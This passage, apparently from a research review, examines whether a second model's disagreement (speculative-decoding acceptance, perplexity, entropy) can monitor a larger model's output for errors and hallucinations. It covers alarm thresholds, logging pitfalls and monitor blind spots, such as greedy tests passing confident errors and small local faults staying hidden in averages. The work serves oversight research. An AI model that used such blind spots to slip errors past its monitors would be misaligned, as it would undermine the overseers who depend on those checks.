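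A companion that reads finished text would score the emitted token directly. Grotov and Malykh use such a companion and justify its surprise as a stand-in for a low acceptance probability. But a small q makes p/q large, so the emitted token would certainly be accepted if the draft model proposed it. The connection holds for the position as a whole. If the target gives a word 90% and the companion gives it 1%, the overlap at that position can't be more than 11%.

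Leviathan and colleagues measured acceptance rates for several pairs of Google models. The models are old, but the comparison across draft models, tasks and sampling settings is unusually complete.

| Target and task | Draft model | Greedy decoding | Sampling at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL (11 billion), translation | Bigram table | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| | T5-small (77 million) | 0.75 | 0.62 |
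| | T5-large (800 million) | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| T5-XXL, news summaries | Bigram table | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| | T5-small | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| | T5-large | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| LaMDA (137 billion), dialogue | LaMDA, 100 million | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| | LaMDA, 8 billion | 0.75 | 0.74 |

A bigram table only records which token tends to follow which, but about a fifth of its proposals were accepted. Agreement on those tokens is no evidence that the companion has checked any content. The task also mattered as much as the draft model. With sampling, a draft model ten times larger raised acceptance by nine percentage points on translation and three on summaries. Moving from translation to summaries also lowered it, by nine points for the small draft model and fifteen for the large one.

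Acceptance also depends on the size of the target. *VIA-SD* (Xian, He and colleagues, 2026) paired the same two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 draft model with two larger Gemma 2 targets on three sets of factual questions. The nine-billion-parameter target rejected 17%, 27% and 21% of the draft's proposals, while the 27-billion-parameter target rejected 27%, 45% and 24%. The larger target is presumably more accurate, so more disagreement probably went with better answers here.

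### Tokens per round, and what the server logs

Engineers mostly care about how many tokens each target pass yields. If every drafted token passes with the same probability a, independently of the others, a round yields one token for certain, a second if the first draft passes, a third if the first two pass, and so on. The expected number is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − a).

With four drafted tokens, each pass produces 3.36 tokens on average at a = 0.8 and 2.77 at a = 0.7. A ten-point drop in acceptance therefore reduces the output per pass by about a sixth, which an engineer would notice as a slowdown.

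Serving software may report a different quantity under the same name. In *Beneath the Tokens*, Sah (2026) ran Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, with a two-token drafter in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. On plain text, the logged acceptance rate was 74.3% for the first drafted token, 62.8% for the second and 68.7% on average. The program appears to count the second token as accepted only when the first was accepted too, because 1 + 0.743 + 0.628 = 2.371, and the logged mean was 2.370 tokens per round. If so, about 85% of the second tokens that the software tested were accepted (0.628/0.743), a higher rate than for the first.

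The logged average thus counts untested tokens as failures, so it falls as drafts get longer even if the agreement between the two models doesn't change. With a true acceptance probability of 0.8 at every position, the logged share would be 72% for drafts of two tokens, 59% for four and 42% for eight. An operator who changes the draft length has to set a new baseline. For systems that change the length automatically from one round to the next, it is better to keep the per-position figures.

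Even though some proposals are discarded, most tokens in the finished text have a test result. Each token either passed a test or replaced a token that failed one, except for the extra token at the end of a fully accepted draft. With four-token drafts and an acceptance probability of 0.8, those extra tokens make up about 12% of the text.

Pooling requests in the log causes a larger loss. Sah's server wrote a log entry about every ten seconds, and each entry could mix several requests. The server handled one request at a time and produced about 193 tokens per second on plain text, so with a typical reply of 500 tokens, one entry covered nearly four replies. A busy server handles many conversations at once, and an operator can tell from its log that the traffic has changed but not which reply needs checking. To monitor single replies, the operator has to record the outcomes for each request.

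### Greedy decoding, temperature and draft trees

Under greedy decoding, a proposed token is accepted only if the two models' most likely tokens match, so each position counts as either full agreement or none. If the target gives two words probabilities of 51% and 49% and the companion gives them 49% and 51%, sampling accepts 98% of proposals and greedy decoding accepts none.

*When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) calculates how far apart the two models must be before a greedy rejection is possible. This depends mainly on the target's margin, the gap between its two highest probabilities. If the margin is larger than √(2 × KL(p‖q)), the greedy test always accepts. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, for example, any margin above 0.20 guarantees acceptance. When the target's top two tokens are nearly tied, even a draft model almost identical to the target can be rejected.

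This makes the greedy test poorly suited to catching confident errors. Suppose the target assigns 95% probability to "1942", while the companion assigns 40% to "1942", 35% to "1941" and the rest to other years. The companion is much less certain, and with sampling the acceptance rate at that position would be at most 45%. But the greedy test always accepts "1942" because it is still the companion's first choice, so the log shows no disagreement.

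Temperature also affects the acceptance rate, but not always in the same direction. Leviathan and colleagues' T5 pairs had acceptance rates 11 to 18 points higher with greedy decoding than with sampling at temperature 1. In the broad-gap example, acceptance falls from 70% to 55% when both models' temperature drops from 1 to 0.5. Lowering the temperature sharpens both distributions, which increases their overlap where the same token is clearly the most probable under both models, but reduces it where one model has no clear top token, as with the companion in that example.

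Some systems draft a tree with several candidates at each position instead of a single sequence. Liu and colleagues show that with these trees in the EAGLE family, a widely used group of drafters, the chance of acceptance is the total probability that the target gives to the companion's top few candidates. Only the order of the values of q matters, not their size. If the tree holds the companion's ten most likely tokens and the target chooses one that the companion ranked ninth at 0.5%, that counts as agreement.

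### How much text an alarm needs

Suppose that acceptance is normally 0.8 and the operator wants to notice a fall to 0.7. If the tests are independent, each has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and the average of n tests has a standard error of 0.4/√n. To keep false alarms rare, the operator sets the alarm three standard errors below 0.8. With 144 tested tokens, the standard error is 0.033 and the threshold is 0.7, so a true fall to 0.7 sets off the alarm only half the time.

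Detecting the fall nine times in ten requires a threshold 1.28 standard errors above 0.7. The standard deviation of a single test is 0.458 at the lower rate, so n must satisfy 0.1 × √n = 3 × 0.4 + 1.28 × 0.458, which gives about 320 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. A monitor could therefore detect the fall within one long reply if the target diverged from the companion throughout.

A local fault is much harder to detect. Suppose the test rejects ten tokens in a 500-token reply, and each of those tokens would normally have passed at a rate of 0.8. The average acceptance rate falls by 10 × 0.8/500 = 0.016, which is less than one standard error (0.018). It would take about 34 such rejections to trigger the alarm. A wrong date may cause only one, which lowers the average by 0.0016.

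Shorter windows make clusters of rejections easier to detect. If all ten rejections fall within one 64-token window, they lower its average by 0.125, or 2.5 standard errors. In a 32-token window, they lower it by 3.5 standard errors. But a 500-token reply contains many such windows, each with its own chance of a false alarm. No window length makes a single rejection stand out, because one test in five fails anyway.

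Real tests are not independent, either. In Sah's plain-text figures, a drafted token passed about 85% of the time when the previous one had passed, and 74% of the time at the start of a draft. Easy and difficult passages apparently come in runs. If that clustering doubles the variance of the average, the operator needs twice as many tokens, 288 and 640 instead of 144 and 320.

The baseline acceptance rate changes with the kind of work. In Sah's tests the logged rate was 68.7% for plain text, 78.9% for tasks that needed reasoning and 79.8% for tool calls, in which the model writes a structured command for other software. When a user moves from tool calls to ordinary prose, the rate therefore falls by about eleven points, slightly more than the drop the alarm was set to detect, and a longer sample only makes the false alarm more likely. An operator would need at least a separate baseline for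 each kind of work.

A monitor could avoid some of the noise by logging the probability of acceptance, β, instead of the random accept-or-reject outcome. Liu and colleagues calculate β for several draft models at once by running each one on text the target has already approved, which requires no further target passes. They use the result to choose the fastest draft model for each request. If β were 1.0 at half of the positions and 0.6 at the other half, logging it would reduce the variance from 0.16 to 0.04, and the operator would need about a quarter as many tokens for the same precision. Logging β also covers the untested positions and removes the effect of draft length, though not the effect of topic.

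### What one system did with the signal

*DSDE* (Yang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from Samsung SDS, used disagreement while the model was running, but to make it faster. The system sets how many tokens to draft in the next round. Long drafts save time in predictable passages and waste work in difficult ones, so the system needs some sign of which kind of passage it is in.

The obvious predictor of acceptance is the draft model's own entropy. On news summaries, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama target and a one-billion-parameter draft model, entropy's correlation with acceptance was −0.339 near greedy decoding and −0.235 at temperature 1. The correlation is negative, as expected, because an uncertain draft model has fewer tokens accepted. But even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 11% of the variation in acceptance.

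Recent disagreement was a worse predictor of single tokens. The mean KL divergence over the previous ten steps had correlations of −0.164 and −0.069. The researchers also tried the ratio of the divergence's variation over the last ten steps to its variation over the last thirty, giving more weight to recent steps. A ratio above 1 is meant to mark a region where the relation between the two models is becoming unstable. The ratio's correlations were 0.128 and −0.031, so the sign changed with temperature. Yang and colleagues conclude that these signals can't predict individual tokens but may still describe a region of text.

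The rule multiplies the variance ratio by a penalty, e²ᵐ − 1, where m is the mean KL divergence in the latest round. The larger the product, the shorter the next draft. For example, if drafts can have two to ten tokens and m is 0.1, the penalty is 0.22. The next draft then has about eight tokens if the variance ratio is 1, or about five if it is 3.

With the Llama pair near greedy decoding, requests took an average of 14.0 seconds under the new rule, 13.8 with AdaEDL, a rival method based on the draft model's entropy, and 13.4 with the best fixed draft length for each dataset. Without speculative decoding, they took 38.4 seconds. At temperature 1, the new rule was slower than both AdaEDL and the best fixed length. It did better against AdaEDL with a poorly matched pair, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma target and a two-billion-parameter draft model. Latency on news summaries was 180% of the Llama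 pair's under the new rule and 234% under AdaEDL.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a draft model's confidence is a poor guide when the draft model is often wrong, and that a signal drawn from both models is more reliable. That may matter for oversight, where the companion is usually far weaker than the target. However, the evidence is indirect. The rule combines the variance ratio with the latest mean divergence, so the timings do not isolate the ratio's effect. The experiments also measured latency, not whether unstable regions contained mistakes.

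### Drafters that read the target's hidden states

A prediction head works from the target's final internal activations, and some drafters use activations from more of the target's layers. *EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a drafter that takes activations from a low, a middle and a high layer, compresses them into one vector and adds the token the target has just produced. A single transformer layer then predicts the next token. For later tokens in the same draft, which the target has not yet processed, the drafter uses its own output in place of the missing activations. Li and colleagues train it on responses the target wrote.

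When the target was Vicuna-13B, an older chat model, a separate 68-million-parameter draft model yielded 2.24 tokens per round under greedy decoding, and EAGLE-3 yielded 6.62. At temperature 1, they yielded 1.84 and 5.67. Part of the gap is because EAGLE-3 drafts a tree of candidates. A narrower comparison, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama target, isolates the benefit of giving the drafter more information from the target. Using three of the target's layers instead of only the top one raised the yield on chat questions from 5.37 to 6.13 tokens. According to Zhang and colleagues, prediction heads trained together with the target generally reach higher acceptance rates than heads added afterwards.

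This access to the target's activations also makes acceptance less useful as a warning. If the activations already point to "1942", the drafter will tend to propose the same year, so acceptance is high even where an independent companion might have disagreed. A rejection of such a drafter's token mainly shows that the target's next token was hard to predict from its earlier activations.

*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* uses no second model. A reasoning model drafts an answer partway through its reasoning, continues reasoning, and then checks the draft against its distribution at the end of the reasoning. A rejection shows that further reasoning changed the answer or its wording. An error the model made early and never revisited would pass the check.

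Zhang and colleagues' classifiers benefit from the lack of independence. Their best classifier, built on the prediction head of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, distinguished safe from unsafe prompts in several languages with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for Llama Guard 3, a separate eight-billion-parameter safety model. They attribute the efficiency to the head's use of what the large model has already computed about the prompt, whereas a separate guard has to process the prompt from scratch. But the classifier learned the distinction from 10,000 labelled prompts and did not use the acceptance rate.

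## Does a second model's surprise reveal wrong answers?

A companion model's surprise sometimes reveals wrong answers, most reliably when the companion is the better model. The main evidence is Gorbett and Jana's comparison of seven models. They acknowledge that they did not directly test a companion less accurate than its target, which is the case that matters most for oversight.

### A test with seven models

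The models come from five families and range in size from Google's Gemma-3 with 270 million parameters to Llama-3-8B. The others are Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, a one-billion-parameter Llama, Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Some pairs have a small target and a large companion. Others have two models of seven or eight billion parameters from different developers, to test whether a companion from a different developer can reveal wrong answers without being more capable than the target.

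Each target answered up to 2,000 questions per test with greedy decoding. Answers were a single token on MMLU, at most eight tokens on TriviaQA (the trivia test, run with and without a supporting passage), and a worked solution of up to 256 tokens on GSM8K (the grade-school mathematics test). The companion then processed each question and answer in one pass. The table gives the average AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones.

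| Test | Companion's perplexity | Companion's entropy | Target's own entropy | Target's own perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (15 pairs) | 0.727 | 0.625 | 0.595 | 0.607 |
| GSM8K (15 pairs) | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.584 | 0.533 |
| TriviaQA with a passage (14 pairs) | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.732 | 0.658 |
| TriviaQA without a passage (15 pairs) | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.779 | 0.687 |

On MMLU, the companion's perplexity beat the target's own entropy in 12 of the 15 pairs. The advantage shrank to four points on GSM8K and disappeared on TriviaQA. There, the companion's entropy was slightly ahead of the target's when the question came with a passage, but without one the target's own entropy, which needs no second model, was the best of the four signals.

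The companion's entropy probably worked on TriviaQA because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. That shared difficulty is a useful signal, but it isn't disagreement about the answer. Formatting may also have affected the TriviaQA figures. Llama-3-8B answered 67% of the questions correctly without a passage and only 43% with one, although the passage should have helped. If the eight-token limit cut some of its answers short, part of the best TriviaQA result (0.922, for Mistral's entropy on Llama's answers) may come from detecting truncated answers instead of false ones.

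Gains were most consistent when large companions were paired with small targets. On MMLU, companions with seven or eight billion parameters scored 0.71 to 0.84 on targets with a billion or fewer, compared with 0.51 to 0.65 for the targets' own entropy. A runtime monitor would usually be smaller than its target. Companions with a billion parameters or fewer were paired only with even smaller targets, and those three pairs scored 0.56 to 0.58 on MMLU.

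The signal is most useful to an operator for deciding which answers to trust. Gorbett and Jana sorted the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen's MMLU answers by the seven-billion-parameter Qwen's perplexity and divided them into fifths. Accuracy was 74 percentage points higher in the least surprising fifth than in the most surprising. Sorting by the small model's own entropy gave a difference of 23 points. This pair of models was one of the better ones, with an AUROC of 0.841.

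### Which errors raise the score

Gorbett and Jana tested whether the companion's surprise is higher when only the target is wrong. They divided answers into four groups: both models right, only the target wrong, only the companion wrong, and both wrong. With OLMo as the target and Llama-3-8B as the companion on MMLU, the companion's average perplexity when only the target was wrong was 154 times the average when both were right, and nine times the average of the other three groups. OLMo's own entropy was about the same in all four groups.

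On TriviaQA, with Llama-3-8B as the target and Qwen2.5-7B as the companion, the companion's average perplexity was about 46,000 when only the target was wrong and 97 when both models were right. The average when only the target was wrong was 18 times that of the other groups, while the same ratio for Llama's own entropy was 1.6. Both ratios were lower on GSM8K, at 3 for perplexity and 1.4 for entropy.

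These ratios make the signal look cleaner than it is. Perplexity is an exponential, so a few extremely unlikely tokens can dominate an average. The ratios also imply that surprise is high in other groups. If the peak on MMLU is 154 times the both-right level and nine times the average of the other three groups, then the two groups in which the companion was wrong must average about 25 times the both-right level. In one of those groups, the target was right and the companion was wrong, so its answers are potential false alarms. More answers would fall into this group with a less accurate companion.

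The results for models of similar size also depend heavily on one target, OLMo. Its own entropy predicted its errors on MMLU no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.503, while the companion's perplexity reached 0.896 with Qwen and 0.822 with Llama. In the other four pairs of similar size, the target's own entropy averaged 0.703 and the companion's perplexity 0.686. On the same questions, Qwen's perplexity reached only 0.711 for Mistral's answers and 0.694 for Llama's, so something about OLMo's answers must have made its errors easier to detect. Some of OLMo's wrong answers may not have been answer letters, and any competent companion would assign those high perplexity.

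### When the two models are equally accurate

The worst result came from Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA with a passage provided, where they answered 64% and 65% of questions correctly. Qwen's perplexity on Mistral's answers had an AUROC of 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so perplexity tended to be slightly lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.847 on the same answers.

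Gorbett and Jana conclude that the companion shared the target's gaps in knowledge. That would explain a score near 0.5, but it doesn't clearly explain why right answers were more surprising than wrong ones. Mistral's own perplexity scored even lower, at 0.301. The wording or format of the correct answers may have led both models to assign them low probability.

Across the four tests, the target's own entropy beat the companion's perplexity in all five pairs with an accuracy gap of five percentage points or less.

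| Target and companion | Test | Accuracy gap (points) | Target's own entropy | Companion's perplexity | Companion's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B | MMLU | 0 | 0.720 | 0.584 | 0.605 |
| Qwen-0.5B, Llama-1B | MMLU | 1 | 0.588 | 0.580 | 0.605 |
| Mistral-7B, Qwen-7B | TriviaQA with a passage | 1 | 0.847 | 0.421 | 0.766 |
| Qwen-0.5B, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA with a passage | 3 | 0.778 | 0.616 | 0.521 |
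| Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA without a passage | 1 | 0.851 | 0.597 | 0.747 |

In these pairs, the model's own entropy scored 0.757 on average and the companion's perplexity scored 0.560. For gaps between five and eight points, the companion's perplexity scored higher in three of seven pairs, none of them on TriviaQA.

These pairs weaken one of the paper's more hopeful conclusions. On MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found almost no correlation (0.12) between the accuracy gap and the AUROC of the companion's perplexity, and they infer that a companion from a different family is enough, even if it is no more capable. But that figure matches only the 13 pairs with gaps above five points. Including the two closest pairs raises the rank correlation to about 0.32. With 15 pairs, even that could easily be chance, so the data neither establish a trend nor rule one out. On TriviaQA with a passage, the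 correlation was 0.63 and statistically significant. A companion seems to need knowledge that the target lacks when the task is recalling facts.

On TriviaQA with a passage, the one-billion-parameter Llama scored 55% and Llama-3-8B scored 43%, so using the larger model as the smaller one's companion would have tested a less accurate companion. The results include this pairing for the other three tests but not for this one. Gorbett and Jana expect the signal to degrade as the gap between the models shrinks or reverses, and they say the method requires the companion's distribution to be a better guide to correctness than the target's.

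### Reading an answer, judging it or writing another

Besides reading the target's answer, a companion could judge it when asked, or write its own for comparison. In another method, which uses no companion, the target answers ten times and a small language model groups the answers by meaning to measure how much they vary. Gorbett and Jana compared all of these on model pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five points.

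| Method | Extra work per question | MMLU | TriviaQA with a passage | TriviaQA without a passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion's verdict | one reading pass | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Companion's perplexity | one reading pass | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Companion's entropy | one reading pass | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Companion writes its own answer | one generated answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
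| Target answers ten times | ten generated answers and a comparison | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

The companion's verdicts did about as well as guessing on three of the tests. The result on GSM8K is less clear. Verdicts for eight of the pairs averaged about 0.625 in the main comparison but 0.463, slightly worse than guessing, in a separate run. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It may come from the wording of the question put to the companion, and that sensitivity to wording would be a drawback of verdicts.

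Having the companion write a separate answer gave the best result on three of the four tests, by a wide margin on GSM8K. Presumably, a companion that starts from the question isn't influenced by the target's mistaken steps. Measuring perplexity on only the final number, instead of the whole solution, lowered the average AUROC across eight pairs from 0.663 to 0.618. It improved the result in two pairs and worsened it in six.

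The compute the companion needs to write a separate answer depends on the answer's length. A GSM8K solution can take up to 256 generation steps, while reading the target's solution takes one pass. An MMLU answer takes one step, so the companion can write its own with about as much compute as it needs to read the target's, and doing so gives a slightly higher AUROC.

This method also depends strongly on the companion's accuracy. Comparing two answers gives a yes-or-no signal, whose AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it lets through. Suppose a weak companion solves 40% of the problems that the target solves and never repeats one of the target's mistakes. Its AUROC would be a respectable 0.70, the average of 100% and 40%, even though it would flag 60% of the target's correct answers. In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of the GSM8K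 problems and reached an AUROC of 0.985 on the one-billion-parameter Llama's answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen solved 24% and reached 0.737 on Gemma's.

Gorbett and Jana also tested *routing*, in which a system sends the most surprising questions to the companion for a new answer. They measured the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that routing recovers, averaged over every possible number of questions sent. On MMLU, the companion's perplexity scored 0.803 and the target's own entropy 0.546. On GSM8K, the scores were 0.628 and 0.583. They report that random routing scores 0, but by their formula it would score 0.5, because sending a random third of the questions recovers about a third of the gap. The target's own entropy was therefore barely better than chance on MMLU. Routing to the companion makes sense only if the companion is more accurate than the target; otherwise,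 the system would have to send the question to a person or a third model.

### Comparing whole answers from several models

Hamidieh and colleagues compare the meanings of answers from several models. They add their disagreement score to the target's *inconsistency*, which is one minus the average similarity among its own repeated answers. If the target's answers have a similarity of 0.95 to one another and 0.60 to the companions' answers, inconsistency is 0.05 and disagreement is the difference between the two similarities, 0.35. The total is 0.40, which is one minus the similarity between the target's answers and the companions' answers.

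Across all ten tasks and five targets, the total reached an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.707 for inconsistency alone. Both methods used ten generated answers, with the total using two from each of five models. The total raised AUROC by 0.15 on question answering that combines several documents, 0.14 on questions in a conversation, and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. The figures for single tasks are unreliable, however, because each task had only 100 prompts. The models were right more than 90% of the time on the conversation and translation tasks, so each AUROC there was based on three to nine wrong answers.

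There is no direct test of weaker companions, but the results for the most accurate of the five models on each task are a rough substitute, because every companion to that model is weaker or at best equal. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate, and disagreement alone had an AUROC of 0.346 on its answers. On news summaries, Qwen2.5-7B was the most accurate by a wide margin, and disagreement alone had an AUROC of 0.31. In both cases, the model's right answers tended to attract more disagreement than its wrong ones.

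Averaging the published figures over all ten tasks gives a similar but milder result. Disagreement alone had an AUROC of about 0.54 for the most accurate model and 0.64 for the least accurate one. For the most accurate model, inconsistency reached 0.66 and the total 0.70. Weaker companions were almost useless on their own, but they still improved a score based on the target's own variation.

Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement was more informative on datasets where the models tended to succeed on the same questions (a correlation of 0.72 across datasets). When the models succeed on different questions, a companion's wrong answer raises the disagreement score even though the target is right. Disagreement also rises when many different answers are acceptable, as in summaries. Disagreement works best when there is one correct answer that all the models usually reach and many different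 ways to be wrong.

Other tests on TriviaQA varied the models' sizes. In one, four companions with seven to nine billion parameters checked a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. The AUROC tended to fall as the target grew, but the total still did better than inconsistency alone. In another, Mistral-7B had a single companion less than half its size. The total again did better than inconsistency alone, although larger companions helped more. These results are encouraging for small companions, but the companions had to write answers, and the tests used trivia questions with short answers.

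### Small models reading larger models' text

Older work on *hallucination* (plausible text that is false or unsupported by a source document) comes closer to the case of a weak reader. In *ChainPoll*, Friel and Sanyal (2023) could not get token probabilities from OpenAI for answers by gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, so they had an older OpenAI model, text-curie-001, read the answers instead. The older model's highest entropy at any position in an answer had an average AUROC of 0.550 across four sets of questions, and a score based on its perplexity averaged 0.524.

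The same reader, text-curie-001, did well on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries by 24 older models, some of which produced nearly incoherent text. Its perplexity correlated at 0.458 with human ratings of factual consistency, higher than every more elaborate method tested except one that itself relies on perplexity. Friel and Sanyal attribute the contrast to the models' relative strength. The reader was much better than the worst writers in SummEval, so it assigned their garbled sentences high perplexity, but gpt-3.5-turbo's errors were fluent. Results from weak writers may therefore not hold for strong ones.

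Relative strength is probably not the whole explanation, because Friel and Sanyal got similar results on gpt-3.5-turbo's answers with two larger readers. Both worked for Galileo Technologies, which sells ChainPoll, the rival method their paper promotes. ChainPoll asks gpt-3.5-turbo five times to reason about whether an answer contains a hallucination and counts the "yes" replies. It reached 0.781, but it needs five generated responses for each answer.

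In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on four numbers computed from the probabilities a second model assigns to a text's tokens. The numbers are the lowest and average probability of the tokens in the text, the largest gap in probability between the model's most likely token and the actual one, and the smallest spread between its most and least likely tokens. On question answering in HaluEval, a set of genuine and deliberately false ChatGPT answers, the classifiers reached 95% accuracy using probabilities from BART, a small summarization model. Using probabilities from the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, they reached only 73%.

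That result is weaker evidence for small readers than it looks, because BART did even better, at 96%, when it read the answers without the questions. Without them, it could hardly have been checking whether the answers were true. Quevedo and colleagues suspect that a pattern in how the dataset was made explains this, and Friel and Sanyal had already described one in the length of the answers. The false answers in HaluEval averaged 66 characters and the genuine ones 14. About 90% of the genuine answers were shorter than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones, so a rule based on length alone would be right more than nine times in ten.

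The classifiers of Quevedo and colleagues did worse on other tests. On simple true or false statements with no accompanying text, they fell below the baseline. On general questions from users, they reached 81% accuracy by putting almost every answer in the larger class. Sentences that models wrote to continue Wikipedia articles provide more useful evidence, because the errors arose naturally. When a 13-billion-parameter Llama wrote the text, the old GPT-2 scored 0.618 as the second model and a seven-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.563, on a measure that combines precision with the share of errors found. The second model's size apparently mattered little, although both scores came from classifiers trained on labelled sentences, not from raw surprise.

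Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, also found that model size made little difference, using a much richer method. They tested seven reader models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each reader received a source document, a question and an answer, and classifiers used its internal activations to predict whether the answer departed from the source. On RAGTruth, a benchmark with text by six models including GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the best AUROC for each reader ranged from 0.814 to 0.837. A 3-billion-parameter Llama scored slightly higher than an 8-billion-parameter one.

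The reader models also worked on text from stronger models. With Qwen2.5-7B as the reader, the AUROC was 0.849 for GPT-4's text and 0.833 for text by a seven-billion-parameter Llama. So a small model can help check a much more capable one, at least when the source document is available.

However, this method relies on trained classifiers rather than raw disagreement. Singh and colleagues trained a general classifier on about 72,000 labelled examples and a specialist one on 10,563 from RAGTruth. Perplexity was only one of 18 kinds of feature. Measures of the reader's attention, such as how much it attended to the source document, accounted for over 88% of feature importance in one component of the classifier. Some features were the same for every reader, including the answer's length relative to the source and the score from a separate, ready-made hallucination detector. These shared features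 probably explain some of the similarity between small and large readers.

Training also limited how well the method transferred. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark Singh and colleagues kept out of training, the method's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims averaged between 67% and 70%. MiniCheck-FT5, a specialized fact-checking model, reached 75%. The researchers attribute the shortfall mainly to the benchmark's longer source documents, since they had cut training documents to 1,200 characters.

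A source document can help with verdicts too. In *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models*, Cheung (2025) gave two models, with about 1.5 and 2.4 billion parameters, the relevant passage of a company's staff handbook and asked whether each sentence of an answer was correct. A score combining their probabilities of "yes" separated correct answers from partly correct ones with an F1 of 0.81, which balances precision and the share of correct answers found. The dataset has one answer of each kind per question, so accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.67. Cheung also chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test data, which inflates the figure.

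Even so, the small models did better than ChatGPT when it was asked to judge the same answers. Checking each sentence separately also worked better than checking the whole answer at once. A small model that can look up the opening hours in the handbook only has to compare two statements, while a model without the handbook would need to have learned the hours in training.

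## Why do two models disagree when the larger one is right?

A companion can assign low probability to a correct answer because of the answer's wording or language, because the answer takes an ability the companion lacks, or because the larger model is reciting text that only it memorised.

### Wording and style

In *Judge Decoding*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025) tested whether better draft text has a higher acceptance rate. The target was Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, and the usual draft model was its eight-billion-parameter relative. They replaced the small model's drafts with answers from GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model, to conversational questions, grade-school mathematics problems and programming tasks. GPT-4o is closed, so they could not run the full procedure. They found that, under greedy decoding, Llama accepted an average of about two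 GPT-4o tokens before the first rejection.

If every token passed independently with probability a, the expected number of accepted tokens would be a/(1 − a), so an average of two corresponds to agreement on about two thirds of tokens. The count also depends heavily on the first few words of a reply, where style probably varies most. Even so, Llama's test rejected high-quality answers almost at once.

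Drafts written by people did little better. The researchers had Llama-405B summarise Wikipedia articles and used the articles' own summaries, which Wikipedia's editors had reviewed, as the draft. Llama-405B rejected a substantial share of the tokens. The researchers also swapped the two Llama models, so that Llama-405B drafted and the eight-billion-parameter model checked. The drafts were now better, but the number of accepted tokens fell slightly, so acceptance does not measure the quality of a draft. Overlap is the same whichever model drafts, so the swap could change the result only by changing the text on which the models were compared.

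Bachmann and colleagues trained a small classifier on the target's internal activations to find out how many rejections were unnecessary. They used 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and marked the mistaken tokens in the wrong answers. A drafted token passed if either the standard test or the classifier accepted it. The average number of accepted tokens per round rose from 6.3 to 19.7, and accuracy on the benchmarks hardly changed. The new system drafted 25 tokens at a time and the old one 10, but the standard test gains little from longer drafts. Most of its rejections had therefore not improved the answers. However, the classifier depended on its labelled examples. When the researchers removed the programming examples from its training data, accuracy on programming tasks fell from 86.6% to 80.4%, compared with 71.3% for the draft model alone.

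*Beyond Tokens* (2026) measures the effect of wording more directly. It compares 20,496 pairs of reasoning steps. In each pair, one step came from strict token-by-token checking and the other from the draft model writing freely. The two steps had the same meaning in 45.8% of pairs, and strict checking had rejected at least one token in 56.5% of those. Two steps with different meanings must differ in at least one token, so about 16,400 pairs involved a rejection, and in roughly a third of these only the wording differed.

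Some of this wording is habit, such as the "wait" that reasoning models often write. *MentorCollab* (2026) reports that when a large reasoning model guides a small one during generation, some methods cause the small model to copy such cues, which lengthens its reasoning without reliably correcting its errors.

The size of a disagreement can help to distinguish differences in wording from differences in substance. In *JuDi*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) compared KL(p‖q) with the scores of AutoJudge, a classifier that learns which drafted tokens matter. Its training labels come from swapping a token and checking whether the final answer changes. On grade-school mathematics, the average divergence rose steadily with AutoJudge's score, while the entropy of either model showed no clear relation to it. The divergence was low for a difference in capitalisation and high when the draft wrote "4/4"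 where the calculation needed "4/1". Presumably the target gives a fair probability to each of two harmless wordings, even when it prefers one.

Sun and colleagues then accepted drafted tokens whenever the divergence was below a threshold, except where the target gave its own choice a probability above 90%. With Llama models of one and eight billion parameters, a threshold of 0.6 nats raised the number of accepted tokens per round from 10.6 to 17.4 and lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 85.5%. Averaging the divergence over a whole reasoning step reduced accuracy from 83.1% to 78.6% at about 20 accepted tokens per round, because harmless tokens diluted the divergence of the few that mattered.

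An operator could therefore ignore small divergences with some confidence. But in this experiment, a large divergence marked a place where the small draft model was about to go wrong and the larger target model was right, so the result gives no reason to treat a large divergence as evidence that the target is wrong.

### Language and subject

In *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*, Sandler, Üstün and colleagues (2025) kept the pair of models fixed and changed the language. When the smallest GPT-2 drafted for the largest, the acceptance rate was 62.5% on English web text and 54.5% on Japanese. They also ran Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics in several languages. Japanese had the lowest acceptance rate and the lowest accuracy. The difference between the best and worst languages was 13% for acceptance and 52% for accuracy.

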